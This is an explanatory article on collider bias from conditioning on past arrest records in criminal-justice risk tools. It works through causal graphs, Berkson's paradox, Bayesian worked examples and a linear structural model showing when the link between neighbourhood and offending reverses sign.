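# Collider bias from conditioning on past arrests

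## Arrest records, risk scores and common effects

Collider bias is a statistical distortion that arises when an analyst holds fixed a variable that two other variables both influence. Statisticians call this variable a collider, or a common effect, because two arrows run into it in a diagram of causes. A person's arrest record (the number and type of past arrests in official data) is a collider. It depends on both the person's offending (what they actually did, whether or not the police learned of it) and policing intensity (how likely a given offence is to lead to an arrest in a given neighbourhood). Comparing people with the same record can therefore produce a link between neighbourhood and offending that does not exist in the whole population, or reverse a real one. Courts in the United States rely on such comparisons whenever they use a statistical tool that scores people on their records.

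Suppose two people of the same age have identical records of three arrests for the same kind of offence. One lives in a neighbourhood that the police patrol heavily, the other in a neighbourhood where patrols are rare. The second person has probably offended more, because an offence is less likely to lead to an arrest where patrols are rare.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) analyse a nearly identical case in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. They assume that where people live has little influence on offending and that heavier policing raises the chance of arrest. Under these assumptions, the person from the lightly patrolled neighbourhood has probably offended more, because it takes more offences to be arrested three times where police are seldom around. If past behaviour predicts future behaviour, that person is also more likely to offend again, while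 the person from the heavily patrolled neighbourhood is more likely to be arrested again.

Given the assumptions, the reasoning is correct about these two people. But it would be wrong to conclude that living in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood makes people offend less. How large the difference is, and whether it always runs in this direction, depends on how policing and offending combine to produce an arrest.

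### What risk tools predict

A risk tool uses statistics to score a person's chance of rearrest or reoffending. Judges in the United States commonly consult these scores when deciding whether to detain an arrested person until the case ends, and some also consult them at sentencing. Agencies use the scores to supervise people on probation or parole and to choose who should receive help meant to prevent reoffending. Many common tools rely on a person's age and number of past arrests but not on location.

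*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and G'Sell, 2020) describes the purpose of these tools as estimating how likely someone is to reoffend. Nobody observes offending directly, so developers train and test the tools on rearrest, reconviction or reincarceration as a proxy label, meaning a stand-in for the true outcome. Rearrest is a poor match for reoffending because the police never learn of many offences and sometimes arrest people for crimes they did not commit.

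Random errors of this kind would mostly make a tool's predictions less precise. Label bias, a systematic error in the proxy label, is more serious. For example, if the same offence leads to arrest more often in one place than in another, the predictions of a tool trained on arrest data will partly reflect where the police are.

Replacing arrests with convictions does not easily solve the problem. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments* (2021) notes that the vast majority of American criminal cases end in a negotiated guilty plea, so a conviction may be little better than an arrest as evidence of what happened. The paper's data, a fair example of what a risk tool has to work with, cover a random sample of 300,000 people at arraignment, the hearing at which a court reads out the charges, in one urban jurisdiction. The outcome is whether the police arrested the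 person for a violent crime after release. Because of concerns about bias, the researchers left out race, zip code, marital status, employment history, juvenile record and arrests for minor offences.

The resulting tool could be called neighbourhood-blind, but policing intensity still affects the score through any past arrests among the inputs and through the later arrests used as the label. The researchers acknowledge that bias can persist wherever the discarded variables are associated with the ones they kept.

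### Chains, forks and colliders

We need a model of how arrest records arise to say precisely what goes wrong when we compare people with the same record. A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of its direct causes and unmeasured factors. For arrests, one equation would give a person's offending from their neighbourhood and personal circumstances, and another would give their arrest record from their offending, local policing intensity and luck.

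Researchers usually draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) calls the variable at the tail of an arrow a parent and the variable at its head a child. Children, their children and so on are descendants, and a child with more than one parent is a collider between its parents. Leaving out an arrow means assuming that there is no direct effect. The graph must also include every common cause of any two variables in it.

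Every path through such a graph consists of one or more of three patterns. The effect of conditioning on a pattern's middle variable, which means holding it fixed, depends on the pattern.

In the chain neighbourhood → arrest record → risk score, the middle variable carries the influence of neighbourhood to the score. People from heavily policed places have longer records for the same offending, so they get higher scores. If the tool uses only the record, neighbourhood makes no further difference to the score among people with the same record, because conditioning on the middle variable of a chain blocks the influence that passes through it.

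In a fork, such as past arrests ← neighbourhood → rearrest, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. Living in a heavily policed neighbourhood raises a person's chance of having been arrested before and of being arrested again, which is one reason past arrests predict later ones. Neighbourhood is therefore a confounder, and controlling for it by comparing only people from the same neighbourhood removes that part of the association.

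An arrest record is a collider when both neighbourhood and offending affect it (neighbourhood → arrest record ← offending). Two causes of the same effect can be unrelated, and the path between them carries no association unless the analysis conditions on the effect. Conditioning on it links the two causes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, calls this "explaining away". If one cause is enough to account for the effect, there is less reason to think the other was also present.

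Together, these facts give the rule known as d-separation. A path is closed if it contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable the analyst has fixed. It is also closed if it contains a collider and the analyst has fixed neither the collider nor any of its descendants. When every path between two variables is closed, the model implies that they are statistically independent. Descendants matter because anything the collider causes carries some information about it, so fixing a descendant partly fixes the collider.

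### Test scores and hospital patients

In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey gives an example using real scores from about 1,400 young Americans who sat the SAT, a standardised test with a verbal and a mathematics section. Across the whole group, the two scores rise together, with a correlation of 0.73. Downey then imagines a selective university that admits anyone with a total of 1320 or more. Among the 95 people who qualify, the correlation is −0.33. A student there with a modest verbal score must have a high mathematics score to have been admitted.

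Downey's example also shows that the effect is stronger when the total is fixed more tightly. With a minimum of 700, which excludes few people, the correlation is still 0.69. With a minimum of around 1200, it is close to zero. Downey then looks at a college whose students all score between 1200 and 1300, because lower scorers are not admitted and higher scorers go elsewhere. There the correlation is −0.84, since students with almost equal totals who score higher on one section generally score lower on the other. Matching people on exactly the same arrest record is more like this narrow band than like the selective university.

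The classic case is medical, and this bias is often called Berkson's paradox after Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic. Some doctors of the time believed that diabetes and inflammation of the gall bladder (cholecystitis) were connected, and were removing gall bladders to treat diabetes. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, used invented figures to show how hospital records could suggest such a connection where there was none. In the imagined population, the two diseases were independent and each raised the chance of admission. But among the hospital's patients, people with one disease were more likely than the rest to have the other.

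The link in Berkson's hospital was therefore positive, although many retellings have it negative. Downey, for example, uses a simplified version with different admission rates, finds cholecystitis in about 6% of hospital patients with diabetes and 13% of those without, and attributes a negative result to Berkson as well. Jiang and Ding (2016), in *The Directions of Selection Bias*, confirm that Berkson's own numbers produced a positive association. They explain that the association among hospital patients will appear positive if having both diseases multiplies a person's chance of admission by more than the product of the two separate effects, and negative if it multiplies the chance by less.

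Real patients show the effect too. The epidemiologist David Sackett tested for it in 1979 using interviews with random samples of the general population, as Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* recounts. Respiratory disease and disease of the bones and joints were almost unassociated, with relative odds of 1.06 (1 means no association). Among those who had been in hospital in the previous six months, the relative odds were 4.06. Conditioning on a common effect generally creates a link, but the intuition that one cause "explains away" the other does not settle whether that link is positive or negative. For arrests, the sign depends on how arrests happen.

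### The graph for arrests

The two people with identical records fit into a graph with three variables:

```
neighbourhood  →  arrest record  ←  offending
neighbourhood  →  offending   (possible)
```

Neighbourhood affects the arrest record through policing intensity. The arrow from neighbourhood to offending is marked as possible because researchers disagree about its strength and because it may represent more than a direct effect. Poverty, for instance, could influence both where people live and whether they offend. Strictly, that would be a fork, and poverty would need its own variable.

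If there is no arrow from neighbourhood to offending, the only path between them runs through the arrest record, where two arrows meet, so the path is closed. In the whole population, people in heavily policed places then offend as much as anyone else. Conditioning on the arrest record opens the path and creates an association between neighbourhood and offending. If the arrow is present and offending is somewhat more common in heavily policed places, an analyst who conditions on the record sees a mixture of the real link and the one created by conditioning. When the two have opposite signs, the mixture can be smaller than the real link, zero, or reversed in sign.

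Predicting risk adds two variables to the graph, later offending and rearrest. Past offending influences later offending, and later offending and neighbourhood both influence rearrest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use a graph of this form. Conditioning on past arrests links neighbourhood to past offending and, because past offending influences later offending, to later offending as well. A score built on past arrest records therefore has the same problem, even though it predicts future behaviour.

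### Ways of holding the record fixed

Few analysts set out to condition on a collider. Most do so in the course of ordinary work, and the most common way is simply to use the data that exist. Public bodies usually create records in response to an event, such as a birth, an accident or an arrest, as Hertie Data Science Lab's *Collider Bias in Theory and Practice* warns students of public policy. The 300,000 people at arraignment were all there because of an arrest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues likewise work with 25,918 cases from a large US county in which the police had arrested someone for a felony between 2013 and 2019. People who offended and were never caught are missing from such files, and more of them are missing where the police are few. (Records of police stops raise the same difficulty one step earlier.)

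Conditioning through sample selection is hard to spot because the collider never appears in the analysis. Fenn (2021), in *Collider Bias in Applied Research*, gives a stylised example in which a researcher has administrative data on education and wages from a single locality. Better educated people and better paid people are both more likely to move away, and the data contain only those who stayed, so the estimated benefit of education is too low. The researcher cannot fix this by dropping a variable, because migration is not in the equation.

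Matching conditions on past arrests more deliberately. To test whether a court treats people from two neighbourhoods alike, a researcher will often pair defendants with the same number of prior arrests, reasonably wanting to compare like with like. But if policing intensity differs between the neighbourhoods, the paired defendants will tend to differ in their offending, because arrests depend on both offending and policing.

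Including prior arrests in a regression or risk tool has much the same effect as comparing only people with the same arrest record. If a developer adds neighbourhood to a tool that already uses past arrests, the weight the model gives to neighbourhood reflects differences between people with equal records, even if the developer did not intend that comparison.

Collider bias can also arise from conditioning on a descendant of a collider. A risk score that depends on past arrests is a descendant of the arrest record, so comparing people with the same score, a routine step in checking a risk tool, indirectly conditions on the record.

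Nguyen and colleagues describe a long dispute over when to control for a variable. One side would control for every characteristic measured before the exposure under study, and the other would first ask whether the characteristic is a confounder or a collider. Whether the two sides disagree about arrest records depends on when the exposure began. Suppose a study estimates a neighbourhood's effect on offending. If a person has always lived there, their arrests came after the exposure began, and neither side would control for them. If the person moved there last year, the record predates the exposure. The first side would then control for it, and the second would want to know how the police worked in the place where the person lived before.

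## A worked example: two people with the same arrest record

The arrest graph contains only arrows, so it does not show the size or direction of the difference in offending between people with the same record. We need numbers to find those, and invented ones are enough to show how the calculation works.

Suppose two areas are alike except that the police patrol one heavily and the other lightly. Each person has their own steady rate of offending, and in both areas these rates follow the same gamma distribution, a standard curve for quantities that cannot be negative. The distribution has a shape parameter and a rate parameter, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate. A shape of 1 and a rate parameter of 0.5 give a mean of two offences a year. About 63% of people offend less often than that, and about 5% offend more than six times a year.

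Each offence has a 0.1 chance of leading to arrest in the lightly policed area and a 0.3 chance in the heavily policed one. One person from each area has exactly two arrests in records covering five years.

### From two arrests to a rate of offending

Dividing the number of arrests by the chance of arrest per offence gives a first guess at how often each person offends. At a chance of 0.1, two arrests suggest about 20 offences in five years, or four a year. At 0.3, they suggest fewer than seven, or 1.33 a year. These guesses rely too heavily on the record, because two arrests are weak evidence and a person who rarely offends may have been unlucky.

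Bayes' rule combines the record with what we already know about how offending varies between people. If offences occur at random moments, a person's number of arrests follows a Poisson distribution. Its mean is the person's rate of offending multiplied by the exposure, which here is five years times the chance of arrest. If rates of offending follow a gamma distribution, we update it by adding the number of arrests to its shape parameter and the exposure to its rate parameter, as CRAN's *Gamma–Poisson Conjugacy for One Count Rate* explains.

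| | Lightly policed area | Heavily policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 |
| New shape | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| New rate | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 |
| Expected offences a year | 3 ÷ 1.0 = 3.0 | 3 ÷ 2.0 = 1.5 |
| Expected future arrests a year | 3.0 × 0.1 = 0.30 | 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 |

Both answers combine the average of 2 with the guess from simple division. In the lightly policed area, the two get equal weight, so the answer is 3, halfway between 2 and 4. In the heavily policed area, the record is more informative because the police miss fewer offences, so 1.33 gets three quarters of the weight and the answer is 1.5.

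So the person from the lightly policed area offends twice as often, but the police will arrest the person from the heavily policed area one and a half times as often. A tool that predicts rearrest would be right to rank the person from the heavily policed area higher, but that order would be wrong as a ranking by offending.

### Equal averages, unequal records

Among people with the same number of past arrests, those in the heavily policed area are expected to offend half as often as those in the lightly policed area, even though the two areas have the same average offending rate. With no arrests, the expected rates are 1.0 a year under light policing and 0.5 under heavy policing. With one arrest, they are 2.0 and 1.0, and with five arrests, 6.0 and 3.0.

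Both areas average two offences a year, even though expected offending at each number of arrests is lower in the heavily policed area, because residents there have longer records. Over the five years, they average three arrests, compared with one in the lightly policed area, and a quarter of them have no arrests, compared with half. More of them therefore have arrest counts at which expected offending is high, which exactly offsets the lower figure at each count.

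The effect is weaker if we know only that each person has at least one arrest. Expected offending is then 3.0 offenses a year in the lightly policed area and 2.5 in the more heavily policed one, a much smaller gap than between two people with exactly two arrests. Downey's SAT scores showed the same pattern.

### A true reversal

So far, neighbourhood and offending have been unrelated in the population, and comparing people with the same arrest record has created a negative link between them. For the sign to reverse, the link in the population must be positive. Suppose the shape parameter in the heavily policed area is 1.25 instead of 1, so that its residents commit an average of 2.5 offences a year, compared with 2 in the lightly policed area.

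For the person there with two arrests, the new shape is 3.25 and the new rate is still 2.0, so expected offending is 1.625 a year, compared with 3.0 for the person in the lightly policed area. Among people with two arrests, expected offending is therefore 46% lower in the area where overall offending is 25% higher.

The reversal disappears if offending in the heavily policed area is high enough. If the shape there is *a*, expected offending after two arrests is (*a* + 2) ÷ 2, which reaches 3.0, the same as for the person from the lightly policed area, when *a* is 4. Residents of the heavily policed area would then commit eight offences a year on average, four times as many as in the lightly policed area. Above that point, the person from the heavily policed area is expected to offend more, despite having the same arrest record.

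The break-even point also depends on which record we compare. For people with no arrests, it is an average of four offences a year, and for people with five arrests it is fourteen. An analyst who compares areas at several levels of the record could therefore find a positive link at the bottom and a negative one at the top, with nothing changing except the number of arrests. (A linear model, which the next section takes up, has a single break-even point.)

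### How much depends on the assumptions

Real offending does not fit a gamma distribution neatly. *Methods for Estimating Crime Rates of Individuals*, a RAND study by Rolph, Chaiken and Houchens (1981), analysed data on the crimes that offenders had committed, treating each offender as having a personal rate for each type of crime. No standard distribution fitted every type satisfactorily, and some types apparently did not follow a Poisson process at all.

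A different distribution would change the figures above but not the direction of the difference, as long as both areas share that distribution. Each offence has a 0.9 chance of escaping arrest in the lightly policed area and a 0.7 chance in the heavily policed area, so a person with two arrests is more likely to have many undetected offences where policing is light. The argument does assume that every offence in an area has the same chance of arrest, independently of the others. That assumption would fail if, for example, a first arrest made the police watch a person more closely.

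The difference in past offending carries over to future offending only if there are lasting differences between people. Suppose everyone in both areas offends at the same average rate of two a year. Over the five years, the person from the lightly policed area with two arrests has then committed 11 offences on average (the two that led to arrest and nine that did not), and the person from the heavily policed area nine. That difference is due to luck, and both people will go on to commit two offences a year on average. If rates vary only moderately (a shape of 10 and a rate of 5, which again average two a year), the expected rates after two arrests are 2.18 for the person from the lightly policed area and 1.85 for the other. The more people differ in how often they offend, the more the problem affects predictions.

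The direction of the bias also depends on the count example's assumption that every arrest follows an offence. In reality, the police arrest some people who have done nothing, and they may do so more in one area than in the other.

### Arrest as yes or no

A simpler example allows for mistaken arrests. Half the people in each area have offended, and the record shows only whether the police have ever arrested the person. Under heavy policing, the chance of arrest is 0.30 for an offender and 0.03 for a non-offender. Under light policing, it is 0.10 for an offender, and we try three values for a non-offender.

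Offenders make up 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.03), or 90.9%, of people arrested in the heavily policed area. The same calculation for the lightly policed area gives a different result for each value.

| Non-offender's chance of arrest, light policing | Offenders among the arrested, light policing | Offenders among the arrested, heavy policing | Link among the arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 95.2% | 90.9% | negative |
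| 0.01 | 90.9% | 90.9% | zero |
| 0.02 | 83.3% | 90.9% | positive |

Offending is the same in every row. The sign depends on how much heavy policing multiplies each group's chance of arrest. Heavy policing triples an offender's chance, from 0.10 to 0.30. When a non-offender's chance under light policing is 0.005, heavy policing multiplies it by six, so an arrest in the heavily policed area is weaker evidence of offending than one in the lightly policed area. When that chance is 0.01, heavy policing triples it too, and an arrest is equally strong evidence in both areas. When it is 0.02, heavy policing raises it by only half, and an arrest in the heavily policed area is stronger evidence.

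Among people without an arrest, 41.9% are offenders in the heavily policed area, compared with 47.5%, 47.6% or 47.9% in the lightly policed area, depending on the row. The link between heavier policing and offending is negative in every row, because not having been arrested is stronger evidence of innocence where police look harder.

Now suppose that the police never arrest a non-offender in either area. Everyone with an arrest is then an offender, so the link among the arrested disappears. Among the never arrested, it stays negative, with offenders making up 41.2% in the heavily policed area and 47.4% in the other. This is consistent with the count example, in which the police also arrested only offenders, but the number of offenses among people with the same arrest record still differed systematically between areas. A yes-or-no measure does not capture that difference because it treats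 someone who offended once the same as someone who offended fifty times.

### The cross-product test for explaining away

When two people have the same arrest record, the more heavily policed one seems less likely to have offended, because the policing helps explain the arrests. This reasoning is called explaining away. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a survey of research on how people reason about causes, lists it among the established regularities in how people update their beliefs. But the intuition is wrong in the last row of the table, where, among the arrested, heavily policed people are more likely to have offended.

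Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, identified the property that decides between the two patterns, which they call product synergy. For arrests, it comes down to comparing two products:

```
chance for offender, heavy policing  ×  chance for non-offender, light policing
chance for offender, light policing  ×  chance for non-offender, heavy policing
```

If the first product is smaller than the second, the link among the arrested is negative and explaining away holds. If it is larger, the link is positive, and if the two are equal, there is no link. In the example, the second product is always 0.10 × 0.03 = 0.0030. The first is 0.0015, 0.0030 or 0.0060, so the table shows a negative link, no link and a positive link, respectively.

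*Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013) restates the test and stresses that each outcome of the common effect has its own version. To find the sign of the link among people without an arrest, we repeat the test with the probabilities of not being arrested. For the middle row, the products are 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.693 and 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.873, so the link is negative among people without an arrest, even though it is zero among the arrested.

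The link between policing and offending cannot be zero among both the arrested and the never arrested. Agosta (2013) shows in *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" node distributions* that when all the variables are yes-or-no, two causes that both affect the outcome can remain unlinked for at most one of its two values. Which value depends on how arrests come about. Suppose heavy policing does nothing to catch offenders but adds random sweeps, in which each resident has a 0.03 chance of arrest, while offenders everywhere have a 0.10 chance of arrest by other means. The link then vanishes among the never arrested. Among the arrested it is strongly negative, with offenders making up 100% of those arrested in the lightly policed area and 80.9% in the heavily policed one. VanderWeele and Robins (2007) point out more generally, in *Directed Acyclic Graphs, Sufficient Causes, and the Properties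 of Conditioning*, that some knowledge of the mechanisms behind a common effect can be enough to determine the sign of the link.

### The size of the bias

For yes-or-no variables, Nguyen and colleagues give an exact formula for the size of the link as well as its sign. It applies when the two causes are unrelated in the population. The difference between the areas in the share of offenders among the arrested is

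```
share of offenders × share of non-offenders × (first product − second product)
÷ (arrest rate, heavy policing × arrest rate, light policing)
```

For the first row of the table, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.0015) ÷ (0.165 × 0.0525), or −4.3 percentage points, which is the gap between 95.2% and 90.9%. They also prove that if both causes push the outcome in the same direction, the link between them must be negative for at least one of the outcome's two values. In all three rows, heavy policing and offending both raise the chance of arrest, and the link is negative among people who were never arrested.

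When neighbourhood and offending are already linked in the population, odds are easier to work with than percentages. Jiang and Ding use the well-known identity that the odds ratio in the selected group equals the odds ratio in the population multiplied by the first product divided by the second. Suppose offenders make up 60% of the heavily policed area and 50% of the other, an odds ratio of 1.5. With the chances in the first row, the multiplier is 0.5, so the odds ratio among the arrested is 0.75. Offenders are then 93.8% of the arrested in the heavily policed area and 95.2% in the other, so the association again reverses sign. The reversal ends when the population odds ratio reaches 2, with offenders making up two thirds of the heavily policed area and still half of the other.

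The multiplier depends on ratios of arrest probabilities, not on the differences between them. In all three rows, heavy policing adds 20 percentage points to an offender's chance of arrest and no more than 2.5 to a non-offender's, yet the sign of the link changes from row to row. Differences do determine the direction of the bias in one situation. Jiang and Ding show that if both causes raise the chance of selection, and the exposure adds no more to it for people with the outcome than for people without, the odds ratio among those selected cannot be higher than the true one.

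The discussion so far treats offending as yes or no. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023) extend the rule to counts and continuous measures in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*. They model the logarithm of a person's chance of selection. The regression coefficient in the selected group is correct if the exposure's effect on that logarithm does not depend on the outcome. Otherwise, the error is proportional to the strength of the interaction between exposure and outcome, and equal to it for a Poisson count.

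People without an arrest fit this model exactly. The chance of having no arrest after n offences is 0.9ⁿ in the lightly policed area and 0.7ⁿ in the heavily policed one, so the interaction is the logarithm of 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or −0.25. If everyone averages ten offences in five years, the never arrested average nine in the lightly policed area and seven in the heavily policed one, and the logarithm of 7 ÷ 9 is also −0.25. Gkatzionis and colleagues note that a common correction for selection gives more weight to the kinds of people the data under-represent, but that researchers often estimate those weights without any interaction, even though the interaction produces the error.

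### Hidden causes and imperfect records

The cross-product test assumes that we know the chances of arrest for the people we are comparing, so an unrecorded third cause can make it unreliable. Druzdzel and Henrion give an example in which two causes and a hidden third all raise the chance of an effect. When the hidden cause is present, the chance is 0.99 with both of the others, 0.8 with either one alone and 0.6 with neither. The link is negative because 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594 is less than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. When the hidden cause is absent, the chances are 0.99, 0.2 and 0, and the link is again negative.

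If the hidden cause is present half the time and we cannot tell when, we observe the average chances of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are now 0.297 and 0.25, and the link is positive. In arrest data, the hidden cause might be parole, since a parole officer's checks can lead to an arrest that a patrol would not have made. The link could then be negative both among people on parole and among everyone else, but positive in a file that does not record who is on parole. Druzdzel and Henrion show that this reversal cannot happen with one type of mechanism, the "noisy-OR", in which each cause can produce the effect independently of the others. The random sweeps were an example, but patrols that catch offenders in the act are not, because such an arrest needs both the offence and the patrol.

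Conditioning on a sign of the record, instead of the record itself, has a similar effect. In the middle row of the table, the link among the arrested is zero. Suppose a database flags 80% of people with an arrest as "known to police" and, by mistake, 10% of those without. Among flagged people, offenders make up 71.9% in the heavily policed area and 61.4% in the lightly policed one. The link is positive because a larger share of flagged people in the heavily policed area have an arrest. Nguyen and colleagues' results for descendants of a collider have the same sign. For the same reason, comparing people with equal risk scores can create bias in a different direction from comparing people with equal records.

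## The linear causal model and the point at which the sign reverses

In the count example, the break-even point depended on the length of the record. In a linear model, it is the same for everybody and depends on a few parameters. The model also gives separate results for past and future offending.

### Five variables and four parameters

The model of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues has five variables. Z is neighbourhood, measured by the level of police enforcement there. B0 and B1 are a person's offending in an earlier and a later period, and A0 and A1 are the person's arrests in the same two periods. A0 is therefore the arrest record and A1 is rearrest. Every variable follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the population average. The supplement to the paper gives one equation for each variable:

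```
Z  = U_Z
B0 = βZ + U_B0
B1 = βZ + U_B1
A0 = αZ + γB0 + U_A0
A1 = αZ + γB1 + U_A1
```

The U terms represent the influences that the model leaves out. The parameter α (alpha) is the effect of neighbourhood on arrests among people who offend equally, β (beta) is the effect of neighbourhood on offending, and γ (gamma) is the effect of offending on arrests. The covariance between U_B0 and U_B1 is δ (delta), which measures persistence, the tendency of people who offend more than their neighbours in the earlier period to do so in the later one too. The other U terms are independent of one another and of these two. All four parameters are zero or positive.

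Fixing every variance at 1 limits the possible parameter values. Neighbourhood accounts for β² of the variance in offending, so δ cannot exceed the remaining 1 − β². The unmeasured part of arrests has a variance of 1 − α² − γ² − 2αβγ, which cannot be negative.

### Reading covariances off the graph

The geneticist Sewall Wright worked out in 1921 how to find the covariance of any two variables in such a model from its graph alone. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, sets out the method. List every path between the two variables that does not pass through a collider, multiply the parameters along each path, and add up the products. (When all variances are 1, the covariance of two variables is also their correlation.)

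Two such paths join neighbourhood to the arrest record. The direct arrow contributes α, and the path through past offending contributes β × γ. Only one, the direct arrow, joins neighbourhood to future offending, and it contributes β. The path from neighbourhood to the arrest record, back to past offending and on to future offending contributes nothing, because the record is a collider on it.

Three paths join the arrest record to future offending. Neighbourhood affects both directly, which gives αβ. Neighbourhood also affects the record through past offending, which gives β²γ. Persistence links past offending to future offending, which gives γδ.

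```
Cov(Z, A0)  = α + βγ
Cov(Z, B1)  = β
Cov(B1, A0) = αβ + β²γ + γδ
```

To hold the arrest record fixed, we subtract the product of the two covariances that involve the record:

```
Cov(B1, Z | A0) = Cov(B1, Z) − Cov(B1, A0) × Cov(Z, A0)
                = β − (αβ + β²γ + γδ)(α + βγ)
```

If neighbourhood has no effect on offending, β is 0 and the result is −αγδ, the negative of the product of the parameters along the path that conditioning has opened.

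For other values of β, it helps to rearrange the formula into two parts:

```
Cov(B1, Z | A0) =   β × [1 − (α + βγ)²]    (what remains of the real link)
                  − γδ × (α + βγ)          (the link created by conditioning)
```

The real link shrinks because neighbourhood varies less among people with the same record than among people in general. The sign reverses when β is above zero but the real link is smaller than the part created by conditioning.

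### Where the sign changes

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set α, γ and δ to 0.4 in their simulation and varied β. When β is 0, the conditional covariance between neighbourhood and future offending is −0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or −0.064. Suppose two people have the same record, but one lives where policing is one standard deviation above average and the other where it is one standard deviation below. The first person's expected future offending is 0.15 standard deviations lower, but their expected future arrests are 0.74 standard deviations higher.

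The same method gives the link with past offending, except that 1 − β² replaces δ, because past offending carries over to itself completely.

| β | Past offending | Future offending | Future arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.160 | −0.064 | +0.310 |
| 0.05 | −0.126 | −0.026 | +0.319 |
| 0.10 | −0.094 | +0.010 | +0.327 |
| 0.25 | 0 | +0.108 | +0.343 |
| 0.40 | +0.086 | +0.185 | +0.349 |

Each entry is a covariance with neighbourhood among people with the same arrest record. The covariance with past offending stays negative until β reaches 0.25. At that point α + βγ is 0.5, and the part created by conditioning, 0.4 × 0.9375 × 0.5 = 0.1875, cancels what remains of the real link, 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The covariance with future offending changes sign at a much lower β, about 0.086, where both parts are about 0.069.

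The paper does not state either threshold, but both follow from its equations. *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?* (Ding and Miratrix, 2014) gives an independent formula for the bias from controlling for a common effect of two correlated causes. With neighbourhood and past offending as the two causes, this formula confirms the threshold for past offending, giving zero bias at 0.25. Pearl's general formula for selection on a collider gives the same threshold in its second-to-last line, but the final simplified line drops a term and would put the threshold at 0.235.

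A threshold of 0.086 is low, because at that value neighbourhood accounts for less than 1% of the variation in offending between people. At 0.25, it accounts for about 6%.

### From past offending to future offending

The threshold falls because neighbourhood affects offending anew in each period of the model, so β applies in full in the later period, while the individual difference inferred from the record persists only in part. With δ at 0.4, someone who offended one standard deviation less than their neighbours in the past will, on average, offend only about 0.4 standard deviations less in the future.

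Between the two thresholds, heavier policing is linked to less past offending but more future offending among people with the same record. At a β of 0.1, the person from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably offended less than the other person, but will probably offend slightly more from now on. In this model, the inference from "offended less" to "will offend less" therefore holds only when β is below 0.086.

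Ding and Miratrix describe a similar weakening over a longer path. In their case, an exposure and an outcome each have their own hidden cause, and both hidden causes affect a third variable that the researcher controls for. The resulting bias is roughly the product of four parameters, about −0.008 if each is 0.3. In the arrest model, with β at 0 and the other parameters at 0.3, the bias is −0.09 for past offending (two parameters) and −0.027 for future offending (three).

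From such figures, Ding and Miratrix conclude that this kind of bias is usually a smaller worry than confounding, and that controlling for a variable is generally better. In their example with all the parameters at 0.2, including the correlation between the hidden causes, controlling for the common effect leaves 71% of the original bias. But they count that correlation as an error to remove, and whether it is an error here depends on the research question. If poverty explains the whole link between neighbourhood and offending, a researcher who wants the effect of neighbourhood itself should find none, and controlling for the record moves the estimate in the right direction until it overshoots. A researcher who wants to know where offending is more common should not remove the link.

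The thresholds also depend on the other parameters. The threshold for future offending falls from 0.086 to 0.036 if the effect of neighbourhood on arrests (α) is 0.2 instead of 0.4, and rises to 0.20 if α is 0.6. Raising persistence (δ) from 0.4 to 0.8 also brings it to about 0.20. The negative sign is therefore most robust where policing differs sharply between neighbourhoods and people change little over time. A later section gives estimates of the real parameters.

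### Why the link with rearrest does not reverse

The last column of the table is positive throughout, and in this model it can never be negative. Neighbourhood has the same covariance with arrests in both periods, α + βγ. The conditional covariance between neighbourhood and future arrests is therefore

```
Cov(A1, Z | A0) = (α + βγ) − Cov(A1, A0) × (α + βγ)
                = (α + βγ) × [1 − Cov(A1, A0)]
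```

Because the variances are 1, Cov(A1, A0) is the correlation between past and future arrests, so it cannot exceed 1. Neither factor can be negative, so their product cannot be negative. It is zero only if neighbourhood is unrelated to arrests or if past arrests predict future ones perfectly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues reach the same result with a longer derivation that uses the limits on the variances.

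With all three parameters at 0.4 and β at 0, the correlation between past and future arrests is 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.224, and the conditional covariance is 0.4 × 0.776 = 0.310. Heavier policing in the later period contributes 0.336 to that covariance, and lower expected offending subtracts 0.026.

The shorter argument holds even if the unmeasured influences on arrests are not independent between periods. Some people stand out to the police for years, perhaps because they sleep rough. This persistence raises the correlation between past and future arrests and shrinks the link between neighbourhood and rearrest, but it cannot make the link negative.

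### Linearity and normal distributions

The model adds the effects of neighbourhood and offending, so heavier policing brings the same number of extra arrests to someone who rarely offends as to someone who offends constantly. This assumption is implausible for patrols that catch people in the act, and it affects the sign.

By the rule from Jiang and Ding given earlier, the odds ratio among the arrested is lowered when the effects of policing and offending on arrest add together. They prove the same for effects that add inside a logistic regression, a common way to model a yes-or-no outcome. If a simulation generates arrests in either way, with no interaction between policing and offending, its assumptions therefore guarantee that the odds ratio among the arrested is lowered.

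If policing multiplies the chance of arrest instead, the result depends on whether the record shows only that a person was arrested or counts their arrests. With a yes-or-no record, the link between offending and policing among the arrested can be negative, zero or positive, as in the earlier example with mistaken arrests. Nguyen and colleagues add that when both causes raise the chance of arrest, negative links become more typical as the chance of arrest for a person with neither cause approaches zero. Here that person is a non-offender in a lightly policed area, whom the police will rarely arrest. With a count of arrests, the link stayed negative at every length of record.

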